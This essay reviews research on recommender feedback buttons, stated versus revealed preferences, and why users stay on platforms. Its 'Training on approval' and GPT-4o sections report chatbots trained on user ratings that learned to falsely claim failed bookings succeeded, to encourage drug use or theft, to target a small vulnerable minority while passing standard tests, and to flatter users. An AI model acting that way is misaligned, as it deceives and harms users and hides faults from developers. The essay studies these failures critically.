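Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran what was probably the largest independent test of YouTube's controls. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For most of them, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The button looked the same to everyone who had it, but Mozilla randomly assigned what it did. Depending on the group, it sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested" click, a "don't recommend channel" click or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. In a control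 group it sent nothing.

Mozilla then paired each rejected video with everything YouTube later recommended to the same person. It counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 24 research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest. Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

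Those are relative reductions in something fairly rare. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad, so a 43% cut would lower that to 1.3%. Tubefilter (2022) reported that 39% of participants in the control group received bad recommendations, but 39% was the share of bad pairs among those the assistants judged. Mozilla had deliberately given them many pairs that were likely to be bad.

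YouTube rejected Mozilla's method. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," a spokesperson said in a statement reported by Deccan Herald, adding that such filtering could create echo chambers. The objection has some merit. One of Mozilla's examples of a bad recommendation pairs a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau with a clip by the same presenter about transgender people. A viewer who rejected the first clip may have been tired of the presenter, or only of Trudeau. Mozilla acknowledged that one click need not suppress a whole topic.

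YouTube's objection doesn't explain everything, though. One participant rejected a video of a cow in pain, with a picture of its diseased hoof, and two months later YouTube recommended another graphic hoof video. "Don't recommend channel" is a clear instruction, yet it only reduced the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Some participants may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

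### Tests with automated accounts

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same controls with 139 automated accounts, a month before Mozilla published its report. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, after which that topic filled between a fifth and just over a third of the home page. The account then repeated one kind of objection up to 40 times.

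| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction in the topic on the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 30% to 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The two studies agree about "don't recommend channel" and disagree completely about "not interested". The automated accounts repeatedly rejected videos on a single topic and never chose to watch that topic again. The Mozilla volunteers who used the button rejected about five videos each on average, over up to seven months, and otherwise watched whatever they liked. Both results are therefore plausible, because YouTube's home page may respond well to persistent objections and poorly to occasional ones. The percentages from the automated accounts are rough, because the researchers used only five accounts for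 each combination of topic and control.

Objections also work better on the home page than in the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues found that no control significantly reduced how much of the topic appeared in those recommendations, and Mozilla also found weaker effects there. Viewers who go from one video to the next often choose from that list, so the controls are least effective in the middle of a long session.

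In a survey that Liu and colleagues ran alongside their test, 44% of American adults who used YouTube had never heard of its "not interested" button. Mozilla found that a more convenient, one-click button roughly doubled the amount of feedback. Excluding the heaviest users, people with that button objected 50 times per thousand videos watched, compared with 23 times for people who had only YouTube's own controls. The people with the one-click button didn't watch fewer videos. A platform may therefore receive few complaints because its controls are awkward to use.

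### When the objection stops

TikTok also hides its "not interested" button behind a long press or the share menu. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button on the phone app with automated accounts that had watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. After an initial search, each account watched every video on its topic among the next 200 in its feed. Betting made up 44.5% of the 200 videos shown to an account that watched betting videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied each account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok's servers, so they could compare accounts that had the same history but now behaved differently.

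In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and under 5% for accounts that tapped "not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. In 15 further runs covering all three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. This is a strong result for the button because the accounts using it watched each video on the topic before objecting to it.

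Kaplan and colleagues then made some accounts stop objecting and start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when an account received significantly more videos on the topic than an identical account that kept objecting. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 runs where accounts had objected by skipping videos and in 5 of the 15 where they had pressed "not interested". Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics can reappear within minutes once a user stops pressing the button, but the accounts that relapsed had also started watching the topic again.

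This may be what a user wants for cooking, since people regain interest in things, but it is less welcome for the football fan whose feed drew him into betting. Suppose he taps "not interested" on tipsters' videos for a week and then, after a bad day, watches several. A recommender that relies on the more recent evidence, his viewing, will bring the tipsters back, but his viewing doesn't show whether he has changed his mind or had a lapse. Betting did, however, return less often than the other topics, in one of five runs after "not interested" and two of five after skipping.

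All these audits describe a platform at one moment. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that real users behave less consistently than the test accounts, and that users' feeds may improve measurably but still fall well short of what they expected.

### Editing what the system believes

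Newer controls let people correct what the system has inferred about their interests without waiting for an unwanted video. Instagram introduced one called "Your Algorithm" in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) describes an AI-written summary of the user's recent interests, with a list of topics that the user can boost or mute and to which they can add new ones. TikTok's "Manage Topics" is cruder and offers only broad preset categories, according to WERSM's *Instagram’s New ‘Your Algorithm’ Tool Lets You Edit Your Reels Recommendations*. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can give the feed instructions in plain language by writing a post tagged "dear algo".

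Instagram extended its control to the main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users still can't use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that further tests later that month also failed to address some of users' biggest requests. Users can therefore make detailed requests about topics, but Meta decides what else they can request.

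Much less is known about how well these controls work. Meta's *User Control* says people can ask for more or less of a topic, but it doesn't say how long a request lasts or how much it counts against hours of viewing. Meta doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people use the controls, and there seem to be no independent tests of their effect like those on YouTube and TikTok. Social Media Today expects most people won't use them, as has happened with other settings. It also notes that Meta is taking a risk, because recommended Reels have driven its gains in engagement and people who choose their own topics may watch less.

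A list of inferred interests could still help users notice what fills their feeds, which the older buttons don't do. The football fan may not realise how much of his feed is about betting until he sees "betting tips" near the top of his list. But the list doesn't show whether he had that interest before he used the app or acquired it there. It also describes only topics, while some of the measured effects depend on tone. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made people feel colder towards the other party. Someone who mutes politics to avoid such posts will also lose ordinary political news.

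*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) describes a Bluesky feed that gives users finer control. Users move a cursor around a map of their own interests and set a slider for how strongly their general taste affects the results. Choi and Lee tested it on only five people, all researchers in the field. One recalled briefly looking at a niche subject on an ordinary feed and then seeing it repeatedly in unrelated sessions. Another suggested that a click should affect only the interests in use at the time.

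### A guaranteed limit on unwanted videos

Unlike these controls, the recommender in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) guarantees a particular result. It keeps the expected share of videos that users flag as unwanted below a chosen limit.

In records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, objections are scarce. Only about 29% of the sampled users flagged anything in a month, and more than 95% of those who did flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. People watched about as much of the videos they flagged as of other videos, so a system that relied on viewing time would have missed these objections.

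The method, called conformal risk control, adds a filter to an existing recommender. A model gives each video a score for each user, with higher scores for videos the user is less likely to flag, and the filter removes everything below a threshold. To set the threshold, the platform takes records from n users that it did not use to train the model. For each possible threshold, it calculates R, the average share of recommended videos that those users flagged. It then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

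(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next user flags every video.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the platform has records from 999 users and wants a limit of 1%. R, the flagged share in those records, must then be no higher than about 0.9%. If thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give flagged shares of 1.8%, 1.2% and 0.8%, the platform chooses 0.6, the only one that meets this requirement. The guarantee holds for any underlying recommender, as long as raising the threshold never increases the flagged share and future users resemble those in the records.

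Strict filtering can leave too few videos to fill the screen. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. On Kuaishou's data, this kept unwanted videos within the chosen limit, though the recommendations became more repetitive and somewhat less relevant.

The guarantee covers only what people flag, and it assumes their preferences about unwanted content stay the same. If users come to enjoy videos they would once have flagged, R falls and the platform can lower the threshold. A feed that changed its users' tastes could therefore meet the limit more easily than one that didn't.

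### How forty users can spoil the feed

A shared threshold also lets some users affect everyone else's feed. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small group who coordinated their "not interested" clicks. In the worst case, about 40 people, 1% of the users in the records, lowered the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20% by flagging at most 1% of the videos they saw. The paper measured quality with nDCG, which is higher when the most relevant items are nearer the top of the list.

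The guarantee still holds under the attack, but it becomes too strict. Suppose the limit on flagged recommendations is 2%, and 1% of users flag everything they see. Their flags alone add one percentage point to the average, so the system has to keep everyone else's share of flagged recommendations to about 1%. It does this by raising the threshold, which replaces many harmless videos with ones people have already watched. When the attackers flagged a tenth of what they saw, up to 80% of other people's recommendations were repeats.

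The most damaging strategy is to flag the videos that the system considers least likely to be unwanted, because a rising threshold removes those last. This requires access to the platform's internal scores. In one comparison, when 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of their videos, quality fell by about 10% if they had the scores and about 2% if they had to guess from the number of likes. A group also could not suppress a subject of its choice. Flagging one category of video reduced its exposure no more than flagging the same number of videos at random.

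The proposed repair is to set a separate threshold for each user from that user's own records, so that one person's flags don't affect anyone else. Under the strongest attack, this cut the number of repeated videos by about 99% compared with a shared threshold. It also prevents people who flag a lot in good faith from making the filter too strict for everyone. However, by the formula above, a 1% limit requires at least 99 records from each user, so newcomers would have to start with a preset threshold. The attack and the repair have been tested only in simulations on past data, and a live platform might behave differently.

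### Objecting before a taste changes

A feedback button lets users reject videos they already dislike. Suppose a feed starts showing a football fan videos from betting tipsters. In the first week, while the videos still irritate him, tapping the button repeatedly will probably clear most of them. If a year later he looks forward to them, a better button would make no difference. He may never have seen a video he wanted to reject in between, because each was only slightly further from his old tastes than the one before.

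An instruction that stays in force might work better, if he gives it early enough. If he had muted betting in the first week, the mute could have kept working after his resolve weakened. Alice took a similar approach when she asked her AI assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. He could still remove the mute, but only deliberately. Instagram's mute might work this way, or it might fade when a user starts watching the topic again, as the effect of "not interested" did in a third of the runs on TikTok. To test this, researchers would need accounts that mute a topic and then go back to watching it.

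## Whether clicks and ratings express what people would endorse

A football fan who mutes betting videos on Monday but watches several on Friday gives the platform conflicting signals. Recommenders learn mostly from what people watch and click, because people do both far more often than they change a setting. Relying on this behavior is reasonable only if what people watch is a fair guide to what they would choose after a moment's thought.

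### Two selves with one account

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. When a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

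Their model divides the user into two decision-makers who share an account. An impulsive one reacts only to the post on the screen, while a reflective one thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. In the model, only the reflective one's preferences count as what the user really wants.

The user sees posts one at a time. To the reflective self, a post is worth v on average, but it takes up time the user could spend on something else worth W. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it but still take up time worth W. Each post also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

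A visit therefore has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and an overrun, which lasts p/(1 − p) posts. Adding the two gives

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post is worth 2 to the user, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.9. The user then wants ten posts per visit and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses posts that are harder to resist but no better.

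| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 29 posts and leave the user 9 worse off, so the user stays away. The platform can measure how many posts the user views but not the value of the visit. If it tested the changes one at a time, each would look like an improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. Here that setting is a p of about 0.91, where the user views 20 posts for a net value of zero.

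Moreishness isn't always bad, since posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If the value of a post in this example were 2 + p instead of 2, a visit would be worth 14 to the user at p = 0.5, up from 10, before falling back to 10 at p = 0.9. Viewing and welfare would rise together at first, but then welfare would fall while viewing kept rising. Longer visits can also be a sign of worse service even when users aren't impulsive, for example if somebody has to sit through a series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer the short one that would have answered their question.

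The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats viewing as evidence of happiness. Users' tastes don't change, and on reflection they still judge by their own standards, so the problem differs from that of a feed that teaches people to like angry videos. This should make the error easier to find, because a platform could ask people whether their longer visits were worth it.

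The model optimistically assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, and so will stay away from an app that does them more harm than good. It also assumes that a user's reflective preferences are the ones that count, which Franklin and colleagues would dispute.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to test whether its feed showed people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed.

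Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side and how it left them feeling about each side.

The table shows how the posts that Twitter's ranking chose differed from those in the chronological feed. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts in that feed typically differed from one another.

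| Participants' judgement | Difference from chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards their opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. By that measure, users preferred the ranking. When asked, however, they only slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, and for politics they preferred the most recent posts to those the system had chosen based on their past behaviour.

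The researchers had expected the ranked posts to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a firm that tests its feed for retention would avoid upsetting people. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A feed can apparently hold people's attention while making them feel worse.

The drop in how much people valued political posts is modest, and some participants may have said they didn't want angry posts because that seemed the respectable answer. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Readers reported their feelings towards opponents straight after each post, so the effect on those feelings may not last. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for seven weeks, they detected no change in affective polarisation.

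The audit may understate the ranking's effect, because the chronological feed probably included accounts that people had found through the algorithm.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the participants' answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and selected the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's choices, and they left readers happier.

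Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts by the reader's opponents, and it did not significantly improve how readers felt about those opponents. People who say they dislike hostile posts may mostly dislike the ones that attack their own side.

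Some partisans evidently want to see their opponents attacked even when they have time to think about it. This complicates the idea that people enjoy political fights on impulse but want to avoid them on reflection. A feed that followed these partisans' stated wishes would serve them better but might still make public debate worse.

The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side. This tie-breaking worked because a three-point scale produces many ties, which leaves room for another aim without overriding anyone's answers. But the researchers chose that aim, and the participants had expressed no preference between the tied posts.

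The simulated feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts by opponents that a reader would have welcomed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) got a different result in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a smaller study with a more balanced stock of posts. They gave 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 a minute each to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as usual. Each participant then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind belonged in an ideal feed.

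Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with them more. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had it and excluded four who did not.

In the interviews, each participant designed a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They chose from 15 real Facebook posts and then compared their feed with one that sorted the same posts by engagement. The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and they resembled the engagement feed even less than random selections did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed, which one participant called a "war zone".

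These feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, so stated preferences don't always favour agreeable views. But the participants were choosing for somebody else. One liberal said they would not leave a conservative source out of another person's feed. People may be fairer about what others ought to see than about what they want to see themselves. If so, the study measures their ideals better than their preferences.

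Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves running a company that had to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they put attention-grabbing posts at the top. People who can't tell which news is accurate give a recommender poor guidance, even if they sincerely want accurate news.

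### Twelve seconds of video

The philosopher Étienne Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* (2026) that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence for what people endorse. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and watches another for twelve seconds, and gives six explanations that would all leave the same record. The user may have enjoyed the second video and want more. It may only have caught their eye, in which case they may have no preference between the two, wish they had been shown more like the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. They may have watched it because they hated it. Or they may have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them.

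In Brown's view, the record leaves out the user's second-order desires. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and means much the same as meta-preferences. On this account, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse, which an unwilling addict does not do. A recommender that relies on clicks and viewing time will therefore frustrate second-order desires because of how it is designed, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

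This argument is persuasive about twelve seconds of viewing but too sweeping about behaviour in general. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use without being paid to. Setting a limit is behaviour too, and it reveals a second-order desire quite clearly. So does muting a topic, or unfollowing an account that one still finds hard to ignore. A recommender could learn a good deal from behaviour if its designers gave more weight to acts that take some thought, so that the football fan's mute on Monday counted for more than his viewing on Friday.

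Brown also sees a danger in relying too much on what people ask for. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist, none of which she had asked for. If the services had recommended only what she asked for, she might never have learned something about herself that she was glad to know.

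People can also draw the wrong conclusions from a feed. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because the system is going by her neighbourhood. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like one and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain why they chose a post. The explanation would have to be specific. If Farah learned only that "users like you" enjoyed a post, she would not know whether she resembled them in how she behaved or where she lived.

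### Training on approval

A rating is less ambiguous than twelve seconds of viewing, because someone who presses a thumbs-up button has at least approved of something. Developers have trained chatbots directly on approval, so chatbots are a good test of whether it is safer to maximise than viewing time.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations that the users had rated especially well or badly and adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the well-rated ones more likely. The main chatbot had already undergone safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting.

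In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users described a temptation such as taking drugs or stealing and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.

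Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

Training on approval can teach a chatbot to encourage a few users instead of advising them well, even when most users prefer sound advice. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve of sound advice and two approve of encouragement instead. A chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice to all, and gets 98 approvals. If it can identify the two, it can encourage them and get all 100. Training therefore rewards it for identifying them, and feedback from the other 98 does not protect them. The developer would see satisfaction rise slightly and would find nothing wrong in most of the conversations.

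Standard tests didn't catch the problem either. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues had more success using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of making them, which is harder to detect.

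None of these users were real, and their background descriptions made the vulnerable ones easy to identify, for instance by implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The result held without that hint, but real vulnerability may still be harder to recognise from a conversation. A recommender, however, often has years of data on a person's behaviour. If it learned from star ratings, the same arithmetic would apply to any small group that gave five stars to videos that harmed them.

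### How people rate flattery

Experiments with real people support that simulation's main assumption, that people sometimes approve of replies that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how much chatbots flatter. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

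In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set one version to affirm users about as often as commercial chatbots do and another to affirm them less. People who used the more affirming version afterwards rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these participants also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

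The chatbot influences those ratings. A man who asks whether he treated his sister badly, and leaves the conversation surer that he didn't, has good reason from his point of view to think the advice was accurate. The flattery has changed the standard he uses to judge the advice. Pessimists about recommenders predict this failure, and here a single conversation was enough to cause it, though the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

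In a related experiment with imagined disputes, participants were about as easily swayed when told a reply came from an AI system as when told it came from a person. Flattery also requires no hidden aim, whereas the chatbots that steered people toward particular books were designed to sell those books covertly.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined everyday chatbot conversations for signs that the chatbot might be undermining people's own judgement or control. Where the researchers rated this risk as moderate or severe, a higher share of users' ratings than average were thumbs-up. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the figures don't show that the risky replies caused the approval. But a developer who trained on these ratings would reward such conversations more often than ordinary ones.

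### The GPT-4o update

This affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

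OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on measures such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and making high-scoring replies more likely. As with a feed's ranking formula, the result depends on how much each measure counts. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. It did not establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published around the time it withdrew the update, says more bluntly that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

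User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

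So users supplied both the approval data that helped cause and then hide the fault, and the complaints that helped expose it over a weekend. Most likely, they were judging different things. A thumbs-up rates one reply, and a compliment can be pleasant to receive. Someone who complains that a chatbot flatters everybody is judging how it behaves in general, which requires having several conversations with it or seeing other people's. The people who complained may also not have been the ones who gave the ratings.

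The optimists can fairly count this as a success for user feedback, but the circumstances made the problem easy to notice. The change arrived all at once and affected every kind of conversation, and users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. Flattery is also easy to recognise once it becomes excessive. The episode shows that people will object to a system that pleases them too much, provided they can see it doing so.

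Manipulation by a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained would be much harder to notice. If it had manipulated only 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, that would have been ten million people a week, most of them pressing thumbs-up. The other 490 million would have received sound advice and had nothing to complain about.

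## Whether dissatisfied users leave, and whether platforms lose by it

Complaints helped to end ChatGPT's flattery. When complaints get no response, people can still stop using a product, and optimists expect this threat to keep firms in check. It works only if people leave products that make them worse off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, users wanted to be paid to give up either platform on their own, but would have paid for everyone taking part at their university to give it up together.

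### Leaving alone and leaving together

The researchers first asked university students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else carried on as before. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and taking a sum of money, until the lowest sum they would accept was known to within a $20 range. The researchers had told students that one person from each university would be picked at random and that a computer would generate an offer. If the offer exceeded the lowest sum the student had accepted, the student would deactivate and receive the full offer. Otherwise, the student would keep the account and get nothing. Students therefore had a reason to answer honestly, since someone who would be content with $40 but held out for $80 could miss an offer of $60.

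The researchers then asked students to name their price again, assuming that all the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they let each student choose whether all the participating students would deactivate or none would. They promised to pay the others exactly enough to compensate them, so nobody had to worry about making classmates worse off. Students who chose deactivation without payment then said how much money they would turn down to have everyone deactivate.

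| What four weeks on the platform were worth to its users, on average | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Compared with leaving after the researchers had asked the others to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. The median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 in compensation, but a minority with stronger objections to the platform pulled the Instagram average below zero. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid even more than its users, $65 on average, for the other students to give it up.

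A person can value access to TikTok and still prefer that it didn't exist, because the two judgements involve different alternatives. Users deciding whether to quit alone compare using TikTok with missing out while everyone else is on it, whereas users deciding whether everyone should quit compare it with a campus where nobody uses it. If we value that campus at zero, using TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user. The same user wants $55 to quit alone, so missing out must be worth −24 − 55 = −$79. Users stay because −$24 is better than −$79, although both are worse than a campus without TikTok. As a rough check, non-users, who already live without TikTok among people who use it, put the cost at a similar level.

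A firm that watches who leaves can observe only the $55. It could also raise that figure without improving its product, by making life less pleasant for people who don't have the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't have an iPhone.

Organising a mass departure might not be enough either. Even assuming the researchers had asked the others to leave, TikTok users wanted an average of $39 to leave too. People who left together would therefore have a reason to come back.

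### Limits of the experiment

No campus has tried giving up TikTok in this way. The researchers had said they would carry out the large deactivation at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students. They recruited through a company whose panel included, on average, about 7% of undergraduates at the universities involved, and no university reached the threshold. The researchers concede that their wording may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram study thought there was a 45% chance that the deactivation would happen, so many probably took the question seriously, but they were still guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced.

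The students were also unusual. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and nearly three-quarters of the users in the final samples were women. People unwilling to give up Instagram for a month presumably declined. But 39% of the Instagram users who declined still said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. Selection therefore seems to explain only part of the discontent.

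The share of users who feel trapped is harder to estimate. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, though 60% would have paid for a shared four-week break. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without the app and 46% would have paid for the break. A four-week break is different from permanent removal, and the surveys took place during the summer holidays, when students see less of each other. But the wording of the questions can't explain all the negative values, because students who answered the same questions about map apps valued them positively even when everyone would lose them.

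The researchers asked Instagram and TikTok users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. The most common answer was fear of missing out, given by 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users. But a third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction or a lack of self-control, which can keep people on a platform even if none of their friends use it.

### Using a product more than one intends

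Economists define addiction as a combination of habit, in which use today increases the desire for use tomorrow, and poor self-control, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their phone time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

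To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still spent 19 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

The researchers measured self-control by letting a random group set daily limits that would block an app. The limits were optional, but having them available reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the option for another three weeks. People who expected to stick to their plans without it would have had no reason to pay.

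The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that poor self-control causes 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the limits' effect of 22 minutes because extra use today builds a habit that increases later use. The effect of poor self-control varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that it is less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

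These figures come from the first months of the pandemic, and from volunteers who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Short videos have since become much more common, and the researchers can't say how that has changed the problem. They also guided participants through setting limits, and think that offering the option without guidance would have had a smaller effect.

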